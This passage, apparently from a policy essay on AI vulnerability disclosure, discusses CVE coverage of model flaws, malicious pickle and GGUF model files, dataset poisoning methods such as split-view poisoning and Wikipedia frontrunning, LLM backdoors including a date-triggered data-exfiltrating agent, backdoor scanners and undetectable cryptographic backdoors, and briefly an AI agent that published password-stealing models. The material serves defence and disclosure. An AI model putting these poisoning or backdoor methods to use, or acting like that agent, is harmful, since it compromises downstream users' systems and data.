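NVIDIA thinks the answer to both is almost always no. If an attacker copies a model by sending it a huge number of queries, the application should have limited the queries. If a model reveals private data from its training set, the operator should have monitored its use or filtered its output. NVIDIA treats adversarial inputs and jailbreaks the same way, comparing them to SQL injection, an attack in which someone types database commands into a web form. The database runs the commands as designed, and the application that passed them on is at fault.

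The comparison is weaker than it looks. It is fair to blame an application that passes a user's text to a database unsafely, because programmers know how to do it safely, but nobody knows how to build an application around an image classifier so that adversarial inputs can never fool it. This difference decides how many IDs the CVE rules call for. Each application that uses a product insecurely gets its own ID if a secure way to use the product exists. Otherwise, a single ID covers the underlying problem.

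NVIDIA also describes CVE IDs as a way to track "discrete, fixable weaknesses", although the rules call for an ID even when no fix is available. Its summary of the CVE definition includes harm to confidentiality, integrity or availability but omits the broader part about security policies. NVIDIA argues more convincingly that a CVE ID isn't useful if it only repeats that models are susceptible to adversarial inputs, because that gives a security team nothing to act on.

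NVIDIA makes one exception, for deliberate poisoning that implants a reproducible backdoor in specific weights, which are a particular file that people can track. Even then, it often prefers provenance checks, which confirm where a file came from and that nobody has altered it since. These checks would catch a tampered copy of a model, but they could easily miss a backdoor that a developer unknowingly trained in, for example from poisoned web pages, because the file would be exactly what the developer released.

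Palo Alto Networks argues in *Bridging Cybersecurity and AI* (2026) that the CVE program covers vulnerabilities but not malicious components, which leaves out backdoored models and poisoned datasets. It wants a catalogue that assigns identifiers to such risks and is tied into the CVE system, because security teams already use it. The company sells security products, so it would probably gain from a longer list of recognised threats. The White House's AI Action Plan of July 2025 similarly favours federal agencies using existing channels to share known AI vulnerabilities with the private sector.

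The rules allow a CNA to treat a product that someone has modified to become malicious as a vulnerability, and they give backdoors as an example, so Palo Alto Networks overstates the exclusion. A CNA must not assign a number to "general purpose deliberately malicious code". A tampered copy of a well-known model could therefore get a CVE ID, but a model that its maker built to be malicious from the start is closer to ordinary malware and might not. It is also unclear whether a dataset could get an ID, because a CVE record has to name at least one affected product, and a free collection of web pages may not count as a product. Spring and colleagues left open whether a number might sometimes be more useful on the dataset than on the model.

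Cattell, Ghosh and Kaffee (2024) proposed a separate scheme in *Coordinated Disclosure for AI* because many problems with models have nothing to do with security. They define a flaw as unexpected behaviour outside the intent and scope that the developer set for the model. For example, an independent auditor might certify a model as unbiased, and somebody might later discover that it is unfair to a group the auditor never examined. This flaw wouldn't fit the CVE program's definition of a vulnerability because nobody attacked the model, but the people affected would want to know about it.

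Cattell and colleagues propose that developers state a model's intended uses in its model card, a standard document published with the model, and that an adjudication process decide whether a reported problem is valid. Reports need adjudication because everyone expects models to make some mistakes. A report that a spam filter missed one email is nearly useless, while a report of an easy way to get any email past it is valuable. They also point out that hosted models often change without a visible version number, and that outsiders cannot reproduce a problem once it has been repaired.

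There is evidence that the CVE program handled flaws in trained models unevenly. A weakness in Proofpoint's email filter that could let attackers build a copycat of its model received CVE-2019-20634. A weakness in Cylance's malware detector got a CERT/CC note in 2019 but no CVE ID.

Under the proposed definition of a flaw, a developer could avoid most reports by describing a model's purpose vaguely. A new list would also start without the scanners and patching rules that work from CVE IDs. That would be a serious loss in dealing with backdoors, though it hardly matters for bias, which no scanner looks for.

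### Official guidance and existing records

The CVE program could settle much of this argument, and it has been working on guidance for about two years. Its AI working group formed in August 2024, according to the security company Zafran. In a prompt injection attack, an attacker slips instructions into text that a model will read. The group concluded early on that such an attack can have a CVE ID if it exposes personal data or reaches hidden functions, but generally shouldn't if it only gets past a detector.

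By October 2025 the group had drafted a playbook for organisations that release AI products, according to the CVE Program's *CVE Board Meeting Minutes* (2025). The draft dealt mainly with prompt injection and with bugs in how software loads model files. The group emphasised that most problems arise in applications rather than in the models, which is close to NVIDIA's position. Board members discussed whether to release the playbook as a white paper or a blog post, and broadly supported adding worked examples to the CVE website.

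The program doesn't appear to have published the playbook since. Much of its attention has gone to AI tools that find bugs in ordinary software, the subject of a July 2026 forum for which more than 700 people registered (CVE Program, 2026). The AI item on the board's August agenda was a pilot for AI researchers who find vulnerabilities (CVE Program, *CVE Board Meeting Minutes*, 2026). The rules that the program approved the day after that meeting have no section on models, so CNAs still have to decide case by case.

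Maugeri (2025), in *AI-related Vulnerabilities within CVEs*, sorted about 128,000 CVE records from 2021 to 2025 using a system of AI agents he built, in which some agents proposed labels and others criticised them. About 1.57% of the records, or 2,000, related to AI. Roughly two thirds of these were traditional flaws in the AI supply chain. The rest, about 670 records or 0.52% of the total, involved adversarial attacks on AI, and most of the effort to disclose these dated from 2024 onwards. Maugeri compared this group with NIST's 2025 catalogue of attacks and found several categories underrepresented.

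The figure of 670 calls for some caution. If the agents mislabelled just one ordinary record in every 200, they would have produced about 640 false entries, nearly as many as the whole group. The group presumably also includes prompt injection in products such as email assistants, where the CVE ID belongs to the assistant, not the model inside it. The study is decent evidence that CNAs assign CVE IDs to attacks that work through a model, but it doesn't show how often they assign them to flaws in the weights.

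### Three cases

NVIDIA would send a report of a buffer overflow in TensorFlow to the CNA responsible for the library, and so would Cattell and colleagues. TensorFlow has version numbers and maintainers who can patch it. They would do the same for a library that runs code hidden in a model file, but an ID for that library doesn't identify which files are malicious.

Suppose that a printed pattern fools every image classifier anyone tries. Read literally, the rules call for one CVE ID, as Spring and colleagues concluded for gradient descent. But an agency required to patch every known vulnerability could then comply only by switching off its classifiers. NVIDIA is right about this case, though more for practical reasons than because of the definition. A CWE entry would be more useful to developers, and CERT/CC can warn the public without a CVE ID, as it did in 2020. If the pattern fools two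 named detectors and few others, however, it should get a CVE ID, because owners could use it to identify which detectors to replace.

The model flaw best suited to a vulnerability number is a backdoored checkpoint, a saved copy of a model's weights with a backdoor planted in it. For example, someone might add a backdoor to a popular open-weight model and upload the result under a similar name. That file would pass both of NVIDIA's tests, since it violates security when the trigger appears and the problem is specific to that file. Users also have a clear remedy, which is to delete the file. A scanner could recognise it by its hash, a short fingerprint computed from its contents, without analysing the model.

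The rules allow a CVE ID here but don't require one, so someone has to be willing to assign it. The uploader is the attacker and won't do it. A coordinator such as CERT/CC could, since its scope as a CNA covers the cases it coordinates. Backdoored models that researchers publish for study would not qualify, because the rules bar CVE IDs for flaws deliberately built in for research or teaching.

Derivative models are harder to identify, because even a little fine-tuning changes the hash and the scanner no longer recognises the file. The rules are also unclear about how to number them. Products that share vulnerable code share one CVE ID, but a CNA that is unsure whether they share it should assign separate ones. Weights aren't code in the usual sense, so a checkpoint with 500 derivatives could end up with one ID or 501. A single ID seems more useful, because anyone who fine-tuned the checkpoint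 could then see that the warning might apply to them. Some derivatives may have lost the backdoor during further training, and a CNA can list untested derivatives as "unknown".

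## How would a warning about an unsafe model file work?

An investigator can open a model file without running it and read what any malicious code in it would do. This makes malicious code easier to deal with than a backdoor in the model's weights, which is hard to find and prove.

### Why loading a model can run code

To share a trained model, a developer saves it as a file, and whoever downloads it uses a program called a loader to turn the file back into a working model. Many developers still save models with pickle, a tool built into the Python programming language. A pickle file is a list of instructions that Python carries out to rebuild the model. According to *Pickle Scanning*, a guide from Hugging Face, the largest public site for sharing models, the dangerous instructions are the ones that fetch a function and run it. A legitimate file needs these instructions to rebuild the model,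 but an attacker can use them to run commands on the user's computer during loading, before the user enters anything. *An Empirical Study of Safetensors' Usage Trends and Developers' Perceptions* (2025) lists seven other model formats that can carry code.

Hugging Face created the safetensors format to remove this danger. A safetensors file has a short header that describes how the numbers are arranged, followed by the numbers. The loader only reads them into memory, so an attacker has nowhere to put a command.

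Safetensors has become the default format on Hugging Face, according to the company's *Safetensors is Joining the PyTorch Foundation* (2026), but pickle files are still in use. *DITTO* (Qin, Li and colleagues, 2026) examined 10,023 popular repositories (folders that each hold one model's files) created on the site between July 2025 and June 2026, and found pickle files in 9.3% of them. The most popular of these files had 7.2 million downloads a month.

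A safe format protects only the file that uses it. In May 2026 somebody copied the page of an OpenAI model on Hugging Face and told visitors to run a script that came with it. The script installed password-stealing software on Windows computers, regardless of the format of the model's weights. The security company HiddenLayer described the attack in *Malware Found in Trending Hugging Face Repository "Open-OSS/privacy-filter"* (2026).

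GGUF, a popular format for running language models on a personal computer, also holds data rather than code. But a GGUF file usually includes a chat template, which can add text to a conversation before the model reads it. In *GGUF LLM Models with Hidden Malware on Hugging Face Reached 2400+ Victims*, Düzgün (2026) described two models from an account called Mir2k with a Windows trojan stored after the weights, in a part of the file that loaders don't read. Loading the file did not release the trojan, but the template made the model start its answers with a command that would release it if the user ran it. The safetensors loader rejects files with such surplus data, though a safetensors model can still come with a harmful chat template in a separate file.

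### Malicious files and vulnerable loaders

Somebody planted the trojan in the Mir2k files, whereas a vulnerable loader has a bug in the software that opens model files. The existing system already deals with such bugs. PyTorch, a widely used machine learning library, can open pickle files with a "weights only" option that is meant to allow only a short list of harmless functions. Its documentation treated this option as safe. In April 2025 Ji'an Zhou showed that a crafted file could run code even with this option on, according to GitHub Advisory Database's *PyTorch* (2025). Users who had followed the official advice were therefore also at risk.

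The flaw is CVE-2025-32434, which PyTorch fixed in version 2.6.0. INCIBE's *CVE-2025-32434* (2025) gives it a severity score of 9.3 and lists the affected versions. A second flaw in the same option followed in January 2026 and was fixed in version 2.10.0, according to NVD's *CVE-2026-24747 Detail* (2026). CISA assessed the second flaw within three days. It knew of no attacks but rated the possible technical impact as total (GCVE, 2026).

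Upgrading PyTorch protects users against every file that relies on these bugs, including files nobody has found yet. But users still don't know which files are malicious, and anyone who turns the option off is as exposed as before. To identify those files, users would need warnings about the files themselves, and the CVE program mostly excludes deliberately malicious products.

### How many malicious files are there?

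Confirmed cases seem to be rare. Düzgün scanned all 3.27 million public model repositories on Hugging Face on 26 November 2026 and found five malicious models, two from Mir2k and three from another account. The five models had 2,428 downloads in total. *Trojaner in GGUF-Modellen auf Hugging Face* (Cornelißen, 2026) points out that nobody knows how many computers the trojan infected, although Düzgün's headline describes the downloads as victims.

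The scan focused on chat templates and GGUF files, so it probably missed malicious pickles. It also couldn't count anything the site had already removed. Two days earlier, Hugging Face had disabled 13 repositories from a campaign in which an AI agent published models that stole passwords and keys, according to ThreatRoundup's *An AI Agent Built Hugging Face Malware, Then Leaked Its Own Keys* (2026).

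Qin and colleagues checked a narrower sample more carefully. Hugging Face's scanner had labelled 21 of the pickle files in the popular repositories they studied "unsafe". The team read the instructions in all 21 files and found them harmless. An agency that had published those labels as warnings would have been wrong every time, including about a file with 600,000 downloads a month. The team also found nothing malicious in 685 pickle files for which the site had no valid scan result. They didn't check the files labelled "safe" or "caution" by hand, and a study of popular repositories will miss attacks that the site stops early.

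Most of the 21 were fine-tuned versions of YOLO, a family of models that detect objects in images. Their files call a common Python function that attackers can also use. Scanners mostly classify a file by the names of the functions it calls, so they can't distinguish the two uses.

In *Beyond F1*, Lan, Pandurangan and colleagues (2026) tested three scanners at eBay on 70 malicious and 65 harmless test cases they had built. ModelScan was right whenever it reached a verdict, but it reached none on 48 of the 70 malicious cases. ModelAudit caught all 70 but also flagged 60 of the 65 harmless ones. Many of the harmless cases contained unusual code that a cautious scanner might reasonably flag, so the false alarm rates would probably be lower on ordinary downloads. The table compares their results with those of Qin and colleagues, who used real models. The false alarm rates cover only harmless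 files on which the scanner reached a verdict.

| Scanner | Reached a verdict (Lan and colleagues) | False alarms (Lan and colleagues) | False alarms (Qin and colleagues) |
|---|---|---|---|
| ModelAudit | 100% | 92% | Not tested |
| ModelScan | 50% | 0% | 4% |
| Fickling | 81% | 100% | 99.6% |
| PickleScan, which Hugging Face uses | Not tested | Not tested | 25% |

Qin and colleagues built their own scanner, DITTO, which follows a file's instructions without carrying out the dangerous ones, then has a language model judge the purpose of the instructions. In their tests it caught all 92 malicious files and wrongly flagged 0.7% of the harmless ones. That is a big improvement, but at the same rate it would raise about 67 false alarms among the 9,544 pickle files in their survey, of which close to zero may be malicious. An agency could use scanners to decide which files to examine, but an analyst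 should read the code before the agency names anyone. This is practical, since Qin's team checked 706 files by hand.

### What do the hosting sites remove, and whom do they tell?

Hugging Face scans files at each upload and shows a warning on a repository if a scanner flags something in it. Since October 2025 it has also displayed results from VirusTotal, a service that checks files for malware (VirusTotal, 2025). In its guide to pickle, Hugging Face says its scan is "not 100% foolproof" and leaves the final check to the user. According to Cornelißen, the site's virus scan covers only files under 2 GB, and many language models are larger. ThreatRoundup's *Poisoned AI Models on Hugging Face Hid a RAT* (2026) reported that antivirus and pickle scanners raised no alert on the Mir2k files.

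The site's rules call for "immediate action" against malicious code, according to a copy in ConductAtlas' *Hugging Face Content Policy*. Its staff disabled the 13 repositories on the day the campaign began, but by then the uploader had already returned under a new name with a second model that drew no warning.

People who downloaded a file before its removal may never learn that it was flagged. Hugging Face's *Malware Scanning* advises the owner of a flagged repository to delete the suspicious file, after which the repository appears as safe again. Someone who had already downloaded the file would see nothing wrong on returning to the page. Reporting a repository opens a public discussion, according to Hugging Face's *Moderation*, but the discussion may leave little record. In one such thread, *Malware*, a user explained how password thieves were using a repository, and the reply was "we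 disabled the repo".

Hugging Face often has no way to contact people who have already downloaded a model, because most public models can be downloaded without an account. After Hugging Face removed the fake OpenAI repository, HiddenLayer published its own notice for people who already had the files. It told anyone who had run them on Windows to treat the computer as fully compromised, wipe it and change every password stored on it.

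### How would a warning identify the file?

A repository's name is easy to recognise, but its contents can change. Mir2k uploaded its two models on 22 and 24 November with harmless chat templates, then replaced both templates twice on 26 November. Each model therefore has three versions, and somebody who downloaded either model on 25 November has the trojan without the text that triggers it. Hugging Face gives each change a revision number, so a warning can list the affected revisions.

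The most exact identifier is the file's cryptographic hash, usually a 64-character string produced by a method called SHA-256. Renaming the file doesn't change the hash, because the filename isn't part of the calculation. Three of the malicious models Düzgün found were the same file under different names, so they share one hash.

People can also use a hash to check whether a file on another site is the same one. By 29 November Hugging Face had disabled all five repositories, but a model with 173 downloads on Ollama, another popular source of models, had the hash that Düzgün had published. Cornelißen confirmed the match from Ollama's listing without downloading the model.

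However, changing a single byte of a file gives it a completely different hash, and an attacker can do this easily. HiddenLayer found six more repositories with a script that did nearly the same thing as the one in the fake OpenAI repository but had a different hash. Security teams therefore also use pattern rules, which describe telltale features for a scanner to search for. These rules can find altered copies, but they also raise some false alarms. Düzgün published four of them.

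| Identifier | After somebody renames the file | After somebody uploads it elsewhere | After a one-byte change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Repository and revision | Works only if the user recorded them | Fails | Fails for the new version |
| SHA-256 hash | Works | Works | Fails |
| Pattern rule | Works | Works | Usually works |

A good warning would give all three and also explain what triggers the harm, since a Mir2k user who never ran the command has much less to worry about than someone who loaded a malicious pickle.

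### Registers of malicious packages

Programmers have had the same problem for years with packages, the ready-made code they download from public sites. Brown and Harush Kadouri (2023) explained that these sites often removed malicious packages without leaving a public record. The Open Source Security Foundation (OpenSSF), an industry group, therefore started a public register of malicious packages in 2023. OpenSSF accepts reports of packages that somebody made malicious, including through a hijacked account, but not reports of vulnerabilities.

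Each entry gets a number that begins with "MAL" instead of "CVE". OpenSSF's *Detecting Malicious Packages using the OSV API* explains that the entries use the same data format as many vulnerability records, so existing tools can look them up. In OSV's *Vulnerability Database*, the numbers for 2026 had passed 18,700. A typical entry names the package, states that it contains malicious code and adds "No fix available", because the remedy is to remove the package.

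GitHub, the code-hosting company, copies these reports into its own advisory database and alerts developers who use a listed package and have turned alerts on. GitHub's *How we took malware advisories beyond npm* describes coverage of eight package systems, none of which is a site for sharing models. GitHub publishes the reports without human review, because a delay of days would help the attacker. To limit mistakes, it stops the whole import if a batch is unusually large, and its engineers can trace every entry to its source and withdraw a bad batch in one step.

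A register of model files could copy most of this, but alerts and automatic publication would be harder to copy. GitHub can send alerts because software projects keep a list of the packages they use. Many people download a model by hand and put it in a folder, so the register would need to include file hashes, and owners would need a tool that searches their disks for matching files. Automatic publication is riskier for models. GitHub regards malware reports as close to a yes-or-no matter, but the 21 harmless files that Hugging Face labelled "unsafe" suggest that many innocent people would be accused if a register relied on today's model scanners.

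### What does a government notice add after the file is gone?

Deleting a repository doesn't remove the copies people have already downloaded. Press coverage reaches some of those people. heise online's *Infostealer on AI platform Hugging Face disguised as OpenAI repository* covered the May case, and Cornelißen published a German account of the Mir2k files two days after Düzgün's report. But a small clinic whose technician once downloaded a free model probably doesn't follow either site. CISA could ask federal agencies to search for the file's hash, though it couldn't add the file to its KEV catalog without a CVE ID. National response teams could pass the hash on, as ThaiCERT and INCIBE already do with information about software flaws.

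An official notice could also settle conflicting advice. ThreatRoundup told readers to delete the Mir2k models, while Cornelißen told them to stop using the files but keep them until it was clear whether they were needed as evidence. Cornelißen also warned that stopping the trojan's process crashes Windows. Deletion is probably fine for a home user, but a company that may have to report a data breach should keep the file.

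Governments may be better placed than researchers to identify who was responsible. Düzgün traced the five models to two accounts, but nobody has tied either account to a known group. HiddenLayer found infrastructure shared with an earlier attack but said only that the two were possibly linked. Police may be able to get account and payment records that would help identify those responsible. Users can remove a file without knowing who made it, so an agency should publish the hash first and add the attribution later.

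A notice might help most with getting copies removed from other sites. Düzgün's report identified the Ollama copy, which was still available two days later. A direct request from a government agency might have got it removed sooner. An agency generally can't order a foreign site to delete anything, but it can send the file's hash to its counterpart in that country. The site can then search its files for a match without having to trust anyone's account of what the model does.

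## How can an agency show that a dataset is poisoned or a model has a backdoor?

Nobody can read a model's weights the way an analyst reads the code in a malicious file. Analysts can read poisoned data, but the poisoned part may be a few hundred documents among billions. Agencies should expect reports about both backdoored models and poisoned datasets, because poisoning has turned out to be inexpensive.

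### Getting bad data into a dataset

Hundreds of papers had assumed that an attacker could change a model's training data. In *Poisoning Web-Scale Training Datasets is Practical*, Carlini, Jagielski and colleagues (2023) found two ways an outsider could do this to datasets that people use, and called them split-view poisoning and frontrunning.

Split-view poisoning works on image datasets that are too large to share as pictures. LAION-5B, for example, is a list of five billion web addresses with captions. Each user downloads the pictures from those addresses, sometimes years after the list came out. By then some of the domain names have expired, and anyone who buys one can serve different pictures to everyone who later downloads the dataset. The team calculated that in 2023 an attacker could have controlled 0.01% of a related dataset, LAION-400M, or about 40,000 images, for $60.

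An attacker may need to replace far fewer images. Carlini and colleagues replaced 1,000 images in their own copy of the dataset and trained an image recognition model on it. In 60% of attempts, the model gave a chosen picture the wrong label they intended. They also bought some of the expired domains and, without serving any pictures from them, counted more than 800 downloads that an attacker could have poisoned.

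Frontrunning targets datasets built from Wikipedia. These datasets come from official snapshots, which keep whatever was on each page when it was copied. Volunteers usually undo vandalism within minutes, but the copying follows a predictable schedule, so an attacker can time an edit to be copied before anyone removes it. Without making any edits, Carlini and colleagues estimated that an attacker could poison 6.5% of English articles this way, though blocks on suspicious accounts would keep the real figure lower. Of the 35 other language editions they studied, 22 were easier to poison than the English one.

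The researchers told the maintainers of all ten image datasets they had studied about the problem, and researchers at Wikimedia, which runs Wikipedia, acknowledged it before the paper came out. Six of the ten datasets now include a hash of each image, and the team added a hash-checking option to the most popular download tool. This coordinated disclosure for data worked fairly well without a CVE ID or government involvement. But three large datasets released after the paper was public still came without hashes, and a government notice might have reached their makers.

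The team also checked two datasets for signs that somebody had already used split-view poisoning, and found no attack. More recently, INSS (2026), an Israeli security research institute, described how the Russian-linked Pravda network placed manipulated content in open sources, including some Wikipedia editions, from which developers may later collect training data. An agency could document this propaganda by pointing to the public pages, but a backdoor is harder to document because it is meant to stay hidden.

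### How many bad examples does a backdoor need?

*Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-constant Number of Poison Samples* (Souly, Rando and colleagues, 2025) tested researchers' earlier assumption that an attacker must control a certain percentage of a model's training data to poison it. If that percentage were 0.1%, the largest models would be the safest, because 0.1% of their training data is an enormous amount of text. The team, from the UK AI Security Institute, the AI company Anthropic and the Alan Turing Institute, trained 72 language models from scratch, with between 600 million and 13 billion weights. Each model's training data included 100, 250 or 500 poisoned documents, scattered at random.

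The backdoor made a model produce gibberish after a trigger phrase. It failed with 100 poisoned documents but worked with 250 at every model size, although the largest models were trained on over 20 times as much clean text as the smallest. For a model with 13 billion weights, those 250 documents made up 0.00016% of the training text. A person could write that many web pages in a few weeks, and a language model could generate them in an afternoon.

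The team found a similar pattern in fine-tuning. They trained Llama 3.1 8B, an open-weight model from Meta, to refuse harmful requests unless a trigger followed the request. The backdoor's success depended on the number of poisoned examples, and raising the amount of clean data from 1,000 examples to 100,000 made little difference.

These results don't show that 250 web pages would compromise a commercial chatbot. Developers train such a model further after its initial training on web text, and Souly and colleagues didn't test whether the backdoor would survive a realistic version of that further training. In a related experiment, a backdoor that switched the model's language from English to German slowly weakened as training continued on clean text. The largest model in the study was also much smaller than today's leading ones.

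They left open whether more complicated behaviour, such as a harmful action by an agent, would need more examples. *SilentCall* (2026) created a backdoor of this kind by fine-tuning an open-weight agent on pairs of nearly identical conversations. In the poisoned copy, the system date was in 2026 and the agent made one extra tool call, which sent data to an outsider. A date is a dangerous trigger because the attacker doesn't have to do anything to set it off. A company could have tested such an agent thoroughly in December 2025 and had it start leaking data in January.

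### What can checks on the data show?

A matching hash doesn't show that the original data was clean, since a curator who collects a poisoned picture will publish a hash of the poisoned version. A mismatch is also weak evidence of poisoning, because website owners often resize and re-encode pictures. Carlini and colleagues compared a 2018 copy of a dataset of 3.3 million images with the images at the same web addresses in 2023. About 2.9 million images were still online, and 1.8 million of those no longer matched, though probably none had been poisoned.

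A warning that identifies a file by its hash should use SHA-256 rather than MD5. An attacker can prepare a harmless file and a malicious one with the same MD5 hash, then swap them. In *Poison in the Well*, a policy brief for CSET, Lohn (2021) found machine learning libraries that still checked downloads with MD5, about 15 years after researchers broke it.

Provenance records are most useful when combined with hashes. For web data, these records include who controlled a site and when. When Carlini and colleagues looked for real attacks, they searched for domains where both the images and the owner had changed. In the dataset for which they had the original images, only one domain fitted this pattern, and its new owner was serving advertisements. The combined evidence only narrowed the search, and someone still had to look at the images.

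Tracing a trained model back to its training data depends on the developer's honesty. Lohn points out that a developer may not publish the training data, or may publish a clean dataset after training the model on a poisoned one.

Inspecting the data can provide the best evidence, because an agency can show the public the poisoned examples. Documents that end in gibberish are easy to recognise once somebody has found them, but other poison is hard to see even then. Lohn describes an experiment in which researchers made tiny changes to pictures of frogs. The pictures still looked like frogs and had the correct label, but models trained on them mistook planes for frogs.

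If inspectors find suspicious examples, they can test them by training one model with the examples and another without. If only the first model develops the backdoor, the examples caused it. This test would be far too expensive for a large model, but a small one may often be enough, since Souly and colleagues needed the same number of documents, 250, for their smallest model as for their largest. A negative result would be less informative, because a small model might not learn a complicated behaviour that a large one would.

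### What do backdoor scanners find?

An agency will often have only the model. IARPA, the research agency of the US intelligence services, began its TrojAI programme on this problem in 2020, with NIST among the testers. *Trojans in Artificial Intelligence (TrojAI) Final Report* (Reese, Kulp-McDowall and colleagues, 2026) describes the two main methods that emerged. Weight analysis looks for statistical oddities in the weights without running the model. It is fast and works best on small models when the tester has clean ones for comparison, but in large models the traces of a backdoor become too faint to detect. Trigger inversion works backwards to find an input that sets off the backdoor. It takes much more computing but was arguably more successful, especially as the models grew.

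The programme ended without a solution for large language models. Reese and colleagues wrote that traditional detection methods were obsolete for these models because there are so many possible inputs and because triggers can be based on abstract ideas or the course of a conversation.

Microsoft published a more hopeful result a few days later. In *The Trigger in the Haystack*, Bullwinkel, Severi and colleagues (2026) found that backdoored language models tend to memorise the examples that poisoned them. Their scanner gives the model only the formatting that normally comes before a user's message and lets it continue the text, repeating this with 510 different settings. The output often includes poisoned examples, including the trigger. The scanner collects phrases that recur and tests each one by placing it before ordinary prompts.

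The scanner then scores the phrases on three signs of a real trigger. The model processes the trigger almost separately from the rest of the prompt. Its output becomes more predictable, because the backdoor steers it toward the response the attacker chose, and differs sharply from what the model would otherwise have written. The scanner returns a ranked list of likely triggers. It works without prior information about the trigger or what the backdoor does.

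An agency doesn't always need the exact trigger to set off a backdoor. In one small model, a single fragment of the trigger worked about half the time. But Bullwinkel and colleagues found that this varied between models, and similar-looking triggers mostly failed to set off the backdoors that Souly and colleagues planted. An attacker could probably train a backdoor to respond only to the exact trigger.

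Microsoft's *Detecting backdoored language models at scale* (2026) reports that a backdoor scanner had a low false alarm rate in tests on models with up to 14 billion weights. The scanner needs the model's files, so it can't examine a model that outsiders can reach only over the internet. It works best when the backdoor always produces the same response. Backdoors that insert insecure code are harder to detect because the code varies. According to *Compositional Threat Analysis of Latent Compromise in LLM Agent Systems* (2026), the scanner reconstructed a working trigger in most of six such models.

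Triggers based on meaning, rather than a fixed string, are also hard to find. *Discovering Backdoor Triggers* describes a search for triggers such as "the year is 2028". The methods worked on toy backdoors but failed in more realistic settings. *Detecting Hidden Behaviors in LLMs via Activation-matched Finetuning* (2026) came close in two cases. In one, the model misbehaved when a prompt came between two lines from *Romeo and Juliet*, and the method suggested that the trigger involved playing an archaic character. This was a good clue, but none of the suggested prompts set off the backdoor, so an agency would have had a plausible theory but no demonstration.

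Two studies from November 2026 show how easily detectors can flag clean models. The detector in *A Backdoor Trigger Is Legible in Fine-Tune Weights* (2026) flagged every backdoored model in the study, but also two of six clean ones. It flagged those two because their makers had trained them at a quarter of the usual learning rate (which controls how much the weights change at each step). After a correction, it flagged none of the six. The scanner in *Weight-Space Backdoors in Open-Weight LLMs* (2026) labelled all three backdoored models "backdoored" and all five clean ones "suspicious". These labels did separate the two groups, but a company would have good reason to be angry if a government website listed its clean model as "suspicious".

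Some false alarms are hard to avoid because ordinary models have features that resemble backdoors. *Can we find whether models have been backdoored* gives the example of a model that answers in Spanish whenever a prompt begins "Respond Spanish:". This works mechanically much like a backdoor, but the behaviour is unobjectionable. The post concludes that defenders can't find a well-made backdoor unless they know what the attacker wanted. Microsoft's scanner can find simple backdoors without that knowledge, but a person still has to judge whether the behaviour it finds is harmful.

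TrojAI's researchers also found harmful shortcuts that models had learned by accident, which they call natural trojans. For example, a model that has mostly seen cows on grass may take grass as a sign of a cow. An attacker can exploit such a shortcut much like a planted trigger. Users need to know about the flaw whether it was planted or learned by accident, but an agency can't conclude from finding one that someone planted it.

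### Are some backdoors impossible to detect?

Goldwasser, Kim and colleagues (2022) proved in *Planting Undetectable Backdoors in Machine Learning Models* that, under certain assumptions, a model can have a backdoor that cannot be detected. In their example, a bank pays an outside company to train a model that approves or refuses loans. The company delivers an accurate model but keeps a secret key, which lets it get any application approved by altering a few details, such as the last digits of the amount. It could then sell this service to applicants.

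More formally, honest training produces a classifier h that answers +1 or −1. The dishonest company instead produces a classifier h̃ together with a key. For any input x, the key lets the company compute a second input x′, very close to x, for which the answer flips:

h̃(x′) = −h̃(x)

The backdoor is undetectable if no efficient algorithm can distinguish h̃ from h. "Efficient" means that the computing time grows no faster than some fixed power of the problem's size, which excludes methods such as trying every possible key.

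The proof covers any classifier when the tester can only send inputs and read the answers. It uses digital signatures, which let a computer verify who sent a message. The altered loan application contains a hidden signature, and the model flips its answer when the signature is valid. A tester without the key can't forge a signature, and so can't find even one input on which the backdoored model and the original differ. The proof assumes only that secure digital signatures exist, as does much of internet security. But this method doesn't protect the backdoor from somebody who inspects the weights.

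Goldwasser and colleagues proved a stronger result for a narrower set of models, and it holds even when the tester has the weights and the training data. It covers two fairly simple training methods, random Fourier features and a method for networks with a single hidden layer. The attacker uses the correct data and method and tampers only with the random numbers that training starts from. To detect this, a tester would have to solve mathematical problems that cryptographers believe are infeasible to solve, though nobody has proved it. If they are right, the result rules out a universal scanner that can certify any model as clean. It doesn't cover the usual way of training large language models, so scanners like Microsoft's may still work on those.

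*Poisoning-Based Backdoors Are Not Cryptographic* (Kaneko, 2026) showed that an attacker who can only poison data has much less power. The attacker uses labelled examples to teach the model a rule for which inputs are triggers, so ordinary training is enough to learn that rule. A defender with equally many examples can run the same training and learn it too. The attacker therefore cannot install a rule that is too hard for such a defender to learn.

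Kaneko tested two backdoor rules on four language models, with each rule depending on a secret key. When the key was simple, the backdoor worked and the defender could reconstruct the rule, but when the key was cryptographically hard, the backdoor failed and the defender could not reconstruct the rule.

This result could help an agency investigating a known attack, because it may have logs of the inputs that set off the backdoor. It helps less before an attack, because the defender needs a good supply of labelled triggers as well as access to the weights. The proof also covers reconstructing the backdoor's rule rather than detecting whether a backdoor exists. Kaneko excludes attackers who edit the weights directly, a method other researchers have already used to build cryptographic backdoors.

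Even catching an attacker using a backdoor like the one in the loan example might not prove that the backdoor exists. The bank could show that a tiny change to an application flipped the decision. But ordinary classifiers also make mistakes on slightly altered inputs, as CERT/CC warned in 2020, so the company could say that the applicant had found an adversarial input. The bank would need other evidence, such as the key or records showing that the company sold its service.

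### How many flags would be right?

Suppose a website hosts 1,000,000 models and 100 of them have backdoors. An agency scans them all with a scanner that detects 95% of backdoored models and wrongly flags 1% of clean ones. These numbers are invented, and the scanner is probably better than any that exists for large language models. It flags 95 of the 100 backdoored models and 9,999 of the 999,900 clean ones. Only 95 of the 10,094 flagged models, or 0.9%, have backdoors.

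The agency could run a second scanner on the flagged models. If the second scanner is equally accurate and makes its mistakes independently, about 90 backdoored models and 100 clean ones will still be flagged, so just under half of the remaining flags will be correct. The mistakes probably wouldn't be independent, though, because any scanner that examines weights might flag a clean model trained with an unusual learning rate.

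| Models scanned | Backdoored | Correct flags | False alarms | Share of flags that are right |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| All 1,000,000 models | 100 | 95 | 9,999 | 0.9% |
| The 10,094 flagged models, with an independent second scanner | 95 | 90 | 100 | 47% |
| 200 models from accounts already linked to attacks | 100 | 95 | 1 | 99% |

In the last row, the agency uses the first scanner on 200 models that it has reason to suspect, half of them backdoored. Nearly every model it flags is now backdoored. A tip from a finder or a link to a known attacker can therefore help more than a better scanner, though an agency wouldn't know in advance that half of the suspected models were backdoored.

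If the agency starts with the whole site and wants 99% of its public accusations to be right, its second test must average less than one false alarm across those 9,999 clean models. Showing that a scanner is that reliable would require testing it on tens of thousands of clean models. The corrected detector in *A Backdoor Trigger Is Legible in Fine-Tune Weights* raised no false alarms on six clean models, which is statistically compatible with a true false-alarm rate of almost 40%.

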